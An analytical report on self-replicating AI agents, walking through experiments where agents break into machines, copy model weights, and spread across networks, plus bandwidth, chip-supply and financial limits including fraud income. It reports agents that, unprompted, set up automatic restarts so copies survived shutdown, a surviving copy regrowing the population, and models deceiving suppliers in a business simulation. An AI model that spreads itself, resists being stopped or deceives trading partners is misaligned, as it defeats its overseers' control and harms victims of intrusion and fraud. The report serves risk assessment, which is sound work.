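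The figure is easy to reproduce by hand. Air and colleagues say a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes, it makes 16 attempts in 12 hours. If 81% of attempts succeed and no copies are lost, the population multiplies by 1.81 each time, so one copy becomes about 13,000 (1.81^16).

This calculation treats every copy as being as capable as Opus 4.6, but the copies Opus made in the experiment were Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time. If one Opus agent and its Qwen copies each kept working at their own rates, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours, not 13,000. A population made up entirely of Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded 33% of the time, would reach about 100.

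The 13,000 is therefore an upper bound for a hypothetical open-weight model as good at this task as Opus 4.6, with an endless supply of easy targets and nobody removing copies. Such a model may exist soon, since Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, had already matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests. The difference between 100 and 13,000 comes entirely from the success rate, so small errors in that rate matter much more than they would in a forecast of a few hops.

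### A week on a network of 33 machines

The Toronto experiment was slower and more varied. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a prototype AI worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices, and each had at least one known weakness. The team did 15 seven-day runs, each starting with one agent. The agents used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

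A copy in this experiment was usually just the agent program, without the model's weights, and sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. The worm is designed to install the model on any machine it takes over that has a suitable GPU, but the researchers had only 30 GPUs for all 15 runs, so they put these in a shared pool outside the test network. They tested model installation separately, giving the agent administrator access to the target so that it didn't have to break in. It got the model and a new agent running in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for the agent program alone.

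On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and placed copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the number of machines taken over divided by the number of vulnerabilities found (23.1 out of 31.3).

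The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Over the full week, the population grew from one copy to about 21, counting the original. That is 4.4 doublings in 168 hours, or an average doubling time of 38 hours.

This average combines the worm's early spread with a later shortage of targets, so it doesn't describe the worm's speed at any one stage and would have been different in a network of another size. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. If the worm added about 3.3 machines per day until it reached half of the network, it went from one copy to two in seven hours. The last doubling, from about 11 copies to 21, took four days, and by then the worm had already taken many of the easier machines. A network of 33 machines has room for only five doublings, which is too few to show how the same worm would grow in a large network.

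The logistic curve doesn't fit well either. A curve with a ceiling of 33 that reached the halfway point on day five would start with a doubling time of about 24 hours. It would give fewer than four copies after two days and about 26 after seven. If early growth was linear at the observed pace, the worm had about seven or eight copies after two days, and it finished with about 21.

Several features of the experiment could have kept growth from being exponential. Agents reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine. Some machines could be accessed only with passwords found on others, so an agent could be ready to attack before the password it needed was available. The GPU pool could also handle only about ten requests at a time per run, so 20 copies together couldn't do twice as much processing as ten. Shared internet connections limited Slammer in a similar way. Guan and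 colleagues didn't measure how much each factor slowed the worm.

### An accidental test with all the passwords

In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, they had accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing the administrator passwords for the test network. The agents found the file and shared the passwords, and the worm began to spread much faster. The passwords didn't give it more computing power, so the earlier delay must have come largely from working out how to get into each machine.

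After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop all the agents by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and the population grew back from it. Without being told to, agents in two other runs arranged for copies to restart automatically if somebody stopped them. These incidents are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a defender who removes nearly all the copies may gain little if the last few keep the information the others gathered.

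The experiment also suggests that patching one flaw would be less effective against an AI worm than it was against Code Red. The Toronto researchers included three machines with vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training ended. Given published information about these vulnerabilities, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a flaw still protects machines that have no other weakness, but an agent can look for a different way into the others.

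### A model spread across 15 television boxes

An AI population that needs data-centre GPUs can exist only where there are some. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether household devices could be enough. Their team at Anthropic ran one model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, which is far less than a single data-centre GPU.

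According to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), the model had 26 billion parameters and produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a sentence of 20 tokens would take about 50 seconds. In *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства*, Гоменюк (2026) identifies the model as Gemma4-26B-A4B and explains that each box had four gigabytes of memory and held a few of the model's layers. The boxes had to process the data one after another to produce each token.

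The same article later attributes the 0.39 tokens per second to GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model. This contradicts its own description of what ran on the boxes, so Saxton's account is more likely to be right. Anthropic used GLM-5.2 in a separate test on eight Android devices emulated in software. It spread to all eight in four of five trials. The model it installed, Llama3.1-8B, is much smaller than the one on the TV boxes.

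Saxton reports that the emulated devices required no authentication on the connection GLM-5.2 used, so the researchers treated the result as an upper bound. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. The TV box test showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly large model slowly, and the emulated device test showed that a strong model can spread when access is easy. Neither test involved a model running slowly on cheap boxes and spreading to more of them on its own.

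Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a replicator might have a doubling time "of days". At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens per day. Guan and colleagues found that their worm needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target. If spreading to one new machine took 300 calls and the model wrote 500 tokens in each, the writing would take roughly four and a half days, plus the time needed to read the output of commands.

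But one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model occupies 15 boxes, so it must capture 15 more to double, which would take over two months at four and a half days per box. To double in days, it would need to reuse what it learned from the first box on others of the same kind, or install a much smaller model that fits on fewer devices. Reuse seems plausible, since manufacturers sell many identical boxes with identical settings. Reuse would also make the replicator more like an ordinary worm, which doesn't have to reason about each new target.

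Smaller models were not yet reliable enough for the whole task. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware in Anthropic's tests. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This forecast is for the simplified tests, so it doesn't imply that such models could spread equally well among devices with working security.

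### Where the time went

Palisade reports only the total time per replication, so its results don't show whether reasoning, transferring the weights or setting up the new copy took longest. Its failure counts show which steps were difficult, but a step can fail often and still be quick. Replication took less than an hour on average, even when the weights were sent between continents. In some runs, without the researchers suggesting it, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from their own machine. A copy made this way depends on the outside website only during installation.

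In the Toronto experiment, reasoning took most of the time. The agents usually didn't transfer any model weights, and ready-made tools handled much of the installation, which succeeded on 88% of the machines the worm controlled. Attempts to gain control succeeded 44% of the time. They often failed because the model chose a suitable approach but made mistakes in the code. Different copies then tried again on the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

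The deepest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations in a week, so each generation along it took at most about 33 hours, nearly 40 times as long as a hop in Palisade's chain. Faster hardware might narrow the gap, but the tasks also differed greatly. Palisade's targets each had one simple flaw that exposed the login details for the whole machine. Many of the Toronto machines required two steps, first to get in and then to gain full control, and the worm had to deal with several operating systems.

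On the TV boxes, reasoning would take up even more of the cycle because the model generates text so slowly. A faster internet connection would hardly help such a replicator, just as it would hardly have helped Code Red. More efficient models and devices with better chips would help, and Guan and colleagues expect both to shorten the five days their worm needed to reach half of the network.

### Easy targets, supplied chips and no defenders

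Palisade's prompt told each agent which machine to attack, so the experiment left out the search for hosts, which is the slowest step for most random-scanning worms. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If an agent had to examine 200 machines for five minutes each before finding one it could use, a 54-minute hop would take nearly 18 hours. The Toronto worm did search its network, but the search was easy because every machine there was vulnerable and reachable from every other.

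The researchers also supplied the GPUs. All of Palisade's targets had enough GPU memory to run the model. In the Toronto network, only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, but the shared pool let the worm keep spreading before it had captured any of them. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years. At a doubling time of 53 minutes, the population in Palisade's simulator would need more than 20 million GPUs in less than 22 hours, even if each copy used only one. The assumption of unlimited targets therefore fails within a day, and probably much sooner, because most of those GPUs are in machines that an agent couldn't break into.

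None of the test networks had security staff or software trying to stop the agents, so the results provide almost no evidence about the loss rate d. Defences would raise d and also lower the copying rate b, because firewalls and better passwords make attempts fail before a copy exists. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

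This objection is strongest against the speeds. Copies can't spread at one hop per hour if most attempts fail or trigger an alarm, and the experiments can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. The objection is weaker against the finding that models can complete the whole sequence, because the later steps, moving the weights and starting the model, are much the same however hard it was to get in. Most models failed at those steps in 2025, but by early 2026 Opus 4.6 usually completed them.

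## Hardware and bandwidth needed by copies of an AI model

Once an AI agent controls a new machine, it has to copy its weights there and find enough memory to run them. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a 27-billion-parameter model, like the one that made three hops in Palisade's experiment, is a 54-gigabyte file. That is more than 130 million times the size of Slammer's packet, but a fast connection can transfer it in minutes. Finding a machine that can run the model is usually harder.

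### Moving the weights

These are the transfer times for models of various sizes, assuming that the transfer gets the whole connection to itself:

| Model | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27 billion at 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade copied it | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
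| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 trillion at 4 bits | 5 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

Bandwidth limits growth less when the other steps in each hop take longer. Palisade's hops averaged 54 minutes. On a 1 Gbit/s connection, transferring the full 54-gigabyte, 16-bit file would take about seven of those minutes, so even an instant transfer would shorten the hop by only 13%. On a 100 Mbit/s connection, the transfer alone would take longer than the average hop. If the agents moved the full file each time, their connections must have averaged at least 134 Mbit/s.

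Transferring a copy of a five-terabyte model at 1 Gbit/s takes 11 hours, which would be the longest step in the replication cycle unless finding a host took even longer.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Going from 16 bits to four cuts both transfer time and memory use by three quarters. Much of this saving has already been made, though. The 119-gigabyte file that Air and colleagues copied works out at about one byte per parameter, so compressing it to four bits would only halve it.

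Downloading from several computers at once can shorten the transfer. Home connections usually send data more slowly than they receive it, and a computer that uploads at 20 Mbit/s needs six hours to send a 54-gigabyte file. Ten such computers, each sending a different tenth of the file, need 36 minutes.

The gain is larger when many machines are waiting for the same file. A single sender at 1 Gbit/s would take five days to supply 1,000 machines one after another. If every machine starts sending as soon as it has the complete file, all 1,000 have it after ten rounds, or about 72 minutes. If the machines pass on each piece as it arrives, as file-sharing networks do, they can all finish in little more than the seven minutes needed for one transfer. But the group can't receive data faster than its members upload it, so at an average upload speed of 20 Mbit/s per machine, the whole group needs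 about six hours, however they divide the work.

Public weights also remove the limit set by the sending machine's upload speed. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, so only the new host's download speed mattered. At 500 Mbit/s, 54 gigabytes takes 14 minutes. A machine that already runs a popular open-weight model may have the right file on its disk. If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the first copy must leave the developer's data centre through a connection that is available and unmonitored.

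Bandwidth therefore seriously limits the spread of multi-terabyte models and of copies moving between homes, but it hardly slows a mid-sized open-weight model spreading between well-connected servers.

### Which machines have enough memory

AI chips have their own fast memory, and a model runs at full speed only if its weights fit there. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes for Nvidia's H100, 141 for the H200 and 180 for the B200. A 54-gigabyte model fits on any one of these chips. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model needs two H100s or one H200. A 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven H100s or three B200s. A five-terabyte model needs at least 63 H100s, which in practice means eight servers with eight chips each.

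The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts this at about 265 megabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens. At the same rate, an agent with 128,000 tokens of notes and command output would need about four gigabytes. Kimi's design compresses this data, so many other models need more.

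Replicators might get around the shortage of suitable servers by using consumer hardware. Air and colleagues note that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is small enough for a top gaming card, the RTX 5090, although the card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the model only in compressed form. They tested the model on 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, and a compressed copy might perform worse.

### Copies that run but can't spread

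A computer with too little fast memory can still run a model from its ordinary memory, or even read the weights from disk as it needs them. A copy run this way can answer questions, but it may be too slow to make another.

A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the weights involved, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The highest speed for a single stream of text is therefore roughly the memory's reading speed divided by the size of those weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips needs 0.87 milliseconds to read Kimi's 500 gigabytes of weights.

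Suppose an attempt to spread to one machine takes 150,000 tokens of writing, which matches the 300 calls of 500 tokens assumed earlier for the television boxes. For the 54-gigabyte model, the limits are:

| Where the weights are | Reading speed | Tokens per second, at most | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 148 | 17 minutes |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 89 | 28 minutes |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 62 | 40 minutes |
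| Ordinary computer's memory | 80 GB/s (assumed) | 1.5 | 28 hours |
| Fast disk | 5 GB/s (assumed) | 0.09 | 19 days |

If half of the attempts succeed, a copy in ordinary memory produces one successor every 56 hours, so the population grows only if copies survive longer than that on average. Copies on an H100 need to survive an average of only 80 minutes. On a network where administrators find intruders within two days, slow copies can therefore die out, while the same model on better hardware would spread.

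Real systems can be slower or faster than these limits. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs, the chips achieved only about 30% of their stated memory speed, partly because they also had to communicate with each other. Providers can roughly triple the speed of writing by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass.

Speed also depends on the model's design. Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. It needs about twice as much memory as the 27-billion-parameter model but reads only about 10 gigabytes per token instead of 54, so it could generate text around five times faster on the same hardware.

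An agent also has to read, and its reading speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. Each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 billion operations to read each token. An ordinary processor doing a trillion operations per second would take over 22 minutes to read 25,000 tokens of command output. An H100 could do it in a second or two.

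### Splitting a model between machines

A replicator that can't find one large machine could combine several small ones, as Anthropic's researchers did with 15 television boxes. The two main ways to do this both work less well when the machines are far apart.

A model can be split across machines so that each holds some of its layers and passes its results to the next. Even for a very large model, each machine might send only 32 kilobytes per token, which a 100 Mbit/s connection carries in under three milliseconds. Network delay is the bigger constraint. If 15 machines in different cities take 50 milliseconds per hand-off, each token takes at least 0.75 seconds, however fast the chips are. At that rate, a task requiring 150,000 tokens would take at least 31 hours.

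In the second, all the machines work on each layer simultaneously, with each machine handling part of it. Linked chips in a data centre produce text quickly this way, but the machines must exchange results at every layer. With 60 layers, two exchanges per layer and 50 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take six seconds and the attempt over ten days. Communication affects speed even inside a data centre. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) lists network bandwidth and delay, alongside arithmetic and memory, among the constraints on how fast a model can write.

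Splitting a model by layers works better for a group of agents than for one. While the last machine processes one agent's token, the earlier machines can process other agents' tokens, so no machine needs to sit idle. At 32 kilobytes per token, a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens per second in total. Each agent would still generate tokens slowly, but the group could work on many targets at once. Long inputs are a problem on slower connections. An input of 100,000 tokens would require sending over three gigabytes from each machine to the next, which takes more than four minutes at 100 Mbit/s.

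Splitting a copy across 15 machines also makes it easier to lose. The copy stops if any one of them goes offline, so without spare machines its loss rate is about 15 times that of a copy on a single machine.

### How many chips there are

The number of good hosts is large and growing, but a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

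H100-equivalents measure computing speed, not memory, so they are only a rough guide to how many copies would fit. They work fairly well for the B200, which counts as about 2.3 H100s and has 2.25 times the memory, but less well for the H200, which counts as one H100 and has almost twice the memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so gaming cards would add to the available hardware.

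The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend, they added another 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

A replicator could not easily get access to most of these chips. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest site, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites add up to about 4.9 million, roughly a tenth of the estimated stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

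Many of the organisations using AI chips don't own them. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading AI developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of those running. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Other cloud customers and uses such as ranking social media posts account for much of the rest. Many organisations besides the owners therefore have access to these chips, and some probably protect that access badly.

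The concentration of AI chips can help defenders or attackers. Five companies can patch a flaw or change a rule for most of the world's AI chips, which nobody could do for the servers that Code Red infected. But an intruder who gained control of the system that assigns work at one giant site could start more copies there than by breaking into thousands of small servers. Air and colleagues' observation that few internet-facing servers have suitable chips applies to the small servers and has little bearing on insiders or stolen cloud accounts.

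Suppose copies could get 1% of 50 million H100-equivalents. That could run 500,000 copies of the 54-gigabyte model, about 70,000 copies of a 500-gigabyte model or 8,000 copies of a five-terabyte one. Starting from one copy, reaching these populations would take only 19, 16 and 13 doublings. Getting every chip in the world instead of 1% would add fewer than seven doublings, so the size of the pool affects the final population much more than it affects how soon growth stops.

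### When the hardware is full

A population that has filled all the hardware it can get has three ways to keep growing: add new chips, use its existing chips more efficiently, or take chips from other users.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. A population of AI copies that kept a constant share of all chips would now also double about every nine months, more than 6,000 times slower than a population that doubles hourly. But the chip supply itself grows exponentially, unlike the heat budget that limits Freitas's nanomachines.

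Even the nine-month doubling time assumes that chip sales keep accelerating. If sales levelled off at the estimated 33 million H100-equivalents per year, the stock would take about 19 months to double and more than three years to double again. The population would also have to rent or break into any new chips it used.

Greater efficiency could shorten the doubling time somewhat. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from factors such as faster memory and better links between chips. At 4.6-fold growth, a population with a constant share of that capacity could double every five and a half months. Smaller models that match today's larger ones would allow further growth, because more copies would fit on the same chips.

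Taking chips from other users is the only one of these routes that could be fast, but it ends once a population has them all. Going from 1% of the world's chips to 10% takes just over three doublings. The chips are rarely idle, though, so their users would notice. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to supply it is growing 3.4-fold. Its estimates of total demand and capacity still overlap widely, so it is uncertain how soon a shortage will arrive. In a shortage, every chip a copy occupied would be one somebody else was paying to use.

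### Separating the agent from the model

Many agents can share one set of weights, because a chip can read each weight once and use it for many requests. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens per second when contexts are short. That is about 5,600 per chip, enough for 160 agents generating 35 tokens per second each.

A replicator can place its model on a few powerful machines and the much smaller agent program on many ordinary ones, as the worm designed by Guan and colleagues does. This expands the possible hosts from machines with AI chips to almost any computer.

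Growth is still limited by how fast a chip can generate tokens. If each attempt takes 150,000 tokens, a chip that generates 5,600 per second can support one attempt every 27 seconds, whether it serves 100 agents or 100,000. Once the chip is at full capacity, extra agents only share the same output, and growth becomes linear until the worm captures another suitable chip.

The smaller the payload, the more a copy depends on something outside its host:

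| What the replicator copies | Typical payload | What the host needs | What the copy depends on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its own weights | tens of gigabytes or more | enough memory for the model | nothing beyond the host |
| Agent, with weights from a public website | a small program, plus a large download | enough memory for the model | nothing beyond the host |
| Agent that uses a model on another captured machine | a small program | almost any computer | the machine with the model |
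| Text files that define an agent | about 50 kilobytes | almost any computer | a model service |

### Agents made of text files

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, shows how small a payload can get. A few text files define each agent's personality, instructions and memories. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model usually runs on another company's servers. The text files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the 27-billion-parameter model. A home connection that uploads at 10 Mbit/s can send them in 0.04 seconds.

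Some AI safety researchers call agents that spread by copying such files "personality self-replicators". They argue that these agents will probably appear before models that steal their own weights, because current agents can upload a few files, set up a small server and start a program on it. The copies might also evolve. Small changes to the files would make some agents better at spreading or staying online, and those agents would become more common, even if nobody intended it.

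The same researchers expect less harm from these agents than from models that copy their weights. They compare the agents to computer viruses, which make people lose a lot of money and time but don't threaten civilisation. A model service can refuse to serve an agent, and a hosting company can delete its server. The agent can switch to another service, which is easier with open-weight models because many companies offer them. The argument is strongest on how easily the agents can be copied. It is more speculative on whether evolution would matter, since that requires a population to survive for many generations while depending on companies that have reasons to shut it down.

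Hardware also limits these agents, because every token they produce requires time on an AI chip somewhere. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for long contexts, which agents often need. At 35 tokens per second each, that would support about 14 million agents if the chips did nothing else.

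A replicator can also take over agents that other people have set up. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worm, also known as ClawWorm, on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the worm stayed in the agent's files, ran after a restart and tried to spread further. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate depended on the model behind the agent, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

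The worm also spread from agent to agent in chains of up to five hops, the longest the researchers tested. When the agents passed on a fixed file or web page, the text arrived unchanged and the chains averaged more than four hops. When each agent had to write out the message itself, the wording drifted and the average fell to three. A message can gradually become less effective as it is passed on, unlike a model's weights, which usually fail to run if they don't arrive intact.

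Zhang and colleagues then modelled an outbreak among 40,000 agents, about the number of OpenClaw instances in use. They assumed that each agent meets five others per "interaction cycle". With the most easily infected model, the worm came close to its maximum spread in seven or eight cycles. Elsewhere in the paper they say about five cycles, but if infections grew 5.2-fold each cycle, only about 3,800 agents would be infected after five.

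The model doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so it gives no doubling time in hours. In one recorded example, a newly infected agent tried to infect another within two minutes, but only because a new agent had just joined the conversation. Agents in the model also mix freely, whereas real agents probably talk mostly to the same few others, which would slow the worm once it had infected their immediate contacts.

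Running agents in a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the computer and its files, stopped the worm completely in the tests. None of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls turned on.

A worm like this can't create new agents, so it can spread to no more agents than are already running. But each host already has a computer, a network connection and access to a model, all of which its owner pays for.

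## Money: what AI copies could earn and what hardware costs

An AI copy that can afford to rent a machine doesn't have to break into one. If it earns more than its rent, it can save the difference and start another copy. This growth depends on prices and customers, and is usually far slower than the hourly hops in Palisade's experiment.

### Growth by reinvestment

Suppose each copy earns y dollars per day and pays c dollars in rent, and starting another copy costs F dollars. F might include rent paid in advance, a new account and the copy's expenses before it has any income. If the copies reinvest their whole surplus, the population grows at the rate

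r = (y − c)/F

per day. A copy that earns $60 a day, pays $48 and needs $336 to start another has a surplus of $12. The population then grows by 3.6% a day and doubles in about 19 days. With the same rent and starting cost, other incomes give:

| Income per copy per day | Surplus | Change in population per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72 | $24 | +7.1% | doubles in 10 days |
| $60 | $12 | +3.6% | doubles in 19 days |
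| $54 | $6 | +1.8% | doubles in 39 days |
| $49 | $1 | +0.3% | doubles in 233 days |
| $47 | −$1 | −2.1% | halves in 33 days |
| $40 | −$8 | −17% | halves in 4 days |

The last two rows assume that the copies pool their income and have no savings. At $47 each, 48 copies earn enough to pay for only 47 machines, so one copy loses its machine, and another does the next day.

Earning a dollar a day less than the rent therefore shrinks the number of copies much faster than earning a dollar a day more increases it. A new copy costs $336, while giving one up saves only a day's rent. Savings would help a lot, since a copy with $336 in reserve could lose a dollar a day for 11 months. The decline would also stop by itself if the copies had been competing for the same customers, because each remaining copy would earn more.

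### Rent at current prices

The example's rent of $48 a day, or $2 an hour, is now too low to rent an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, or about $71 a day. At that price, a copy that earned $60 a day would lose about $11 a day. If starting another copy required a week's rent in advance, about $496, each copy would have to earn $88.50 a day for the population to double in 19 days.

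Newer chips cost more to rent per gigabyte of memory. An H200 rents for $6.88 an hour and a B200 for $9.52. The B200 costs 3.2 times as much as an H100 but has only 2.25 times the memory. A 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven H100s and must earn $496 a day to break even. A five-terabyte model on 64 H100s must earn about $4,500 a day.

Rental prices also change quickly. The H200's rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November, so any copy with a profit margin smaller than that would have started losing money. Prices also vary between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week of October. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so a small customer would probably pay closer to the advertised price. A copy that earned $75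 a day would make a profit of $9 at the lower price and lose nearly $10 at the higher one.

Sharing chips lowers the cost per agent. Epoch AI estimates that a full rack generates 5,600 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, a B200 rented at $9.52 an hour produces a million tokens for 47 cents. If 160 agents share each chip, each needs to earn only $1.43 a day to cover the rent. But renting the whole rack costs over $16,000 a day, and all the agents on it must find paying work. Whether they can pay for their hardware therefore depends on their combined income per chip.

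### What agents earn from honest business

AI agents have mostly lost money in recent attempts to run businesses. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has put agents in charge of a shop, a café and several online businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think of their own business ideas and try to make a profit with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, starting on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 per business.

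*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, spending about $4.30 for every dollar of sales. These losses don't include the cost of running the models. One business sold two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338 and still lost $503.

Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. Fable's results are better evidence of whether a copy could pay for its hardware, since Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Its revenue was about $44 per business per day, which wouldn't have covered the rent on an H100 even if advertising had been free.

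But the gap is smaller than it looks from the losses. All the sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil. The test was also very short for a new business, and its rules banned unsolicited messages to possible customers.

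Longer trials haven't gone better. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco. Five months after the project became public, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A replicator wouldn't have to pay for a shop or human staff, but would still have to pay for tokens or the chips that produce them.

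The Stockholm café has the same problem. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, when the novelty of an AI manager may have attracted customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

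Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, a profit of about $41 a day, which is still less than the current daily rent of one H100. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Real suppliers would probably stop delivering to an agent that did this.

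Real customers can also exploit the agent. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded one AI vending machine to give away its entire stock. Anthropic found that a single agent running a real shop didn't work financially, so it added a second agent as a manager to put pressure on the first.

Copies could instead sell their labour. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Such work could still earn money, because some clients would accept lower quality at a low enough price.

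Better agents might not solve the problem, because their competitors would have them too. Anyone can run the same open-weight model on a rented H100, so competition pushes the price of its work towards the cost of computing. If a chip reliably brought in twice its rent, more people would want to rent one and the rent would rise. A population of copies avoids taxes and wages, but it has to hide from the authorities and can't sue a client who refuses to pay.

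### What fraud might bring in

Law-abiding companies don't compete for the proceeds of crime. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) gives the main early estimate of what AI copies could earn from it. The paper was written for METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do without human help. It uses the example of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account, and estimates that 5% of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

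At current prices, renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs $258 million, so the estimated income could support a population of roughly that size. The three researchers disagreed about whether AI copies would be likely to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the population doubled every 19 days, it would take about eight and a half months to grow from one chip to 10,000.

The estimate gives the value of a 5% share but doesn't cover how copies would win it. They would have to compete with human criminals, who can use the same models. Banks and companies would also respond as losses grew. Copies would need accounts that could receive the stolen money and pass it on before a bank reversed the transfer.

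Fraud also has a ceiling because the copies share a limited number of victims. If the whole population can take at most R dollars per day, each of N copies earns R/N. The surplus disappears when R/N falls to c, so the population stops growing at

N = R/c

Takings of $200 million a year would pay for about 7,700 H100s. Starting more copies after that would only split the same money more ways, unless they found new victims or another source of income.

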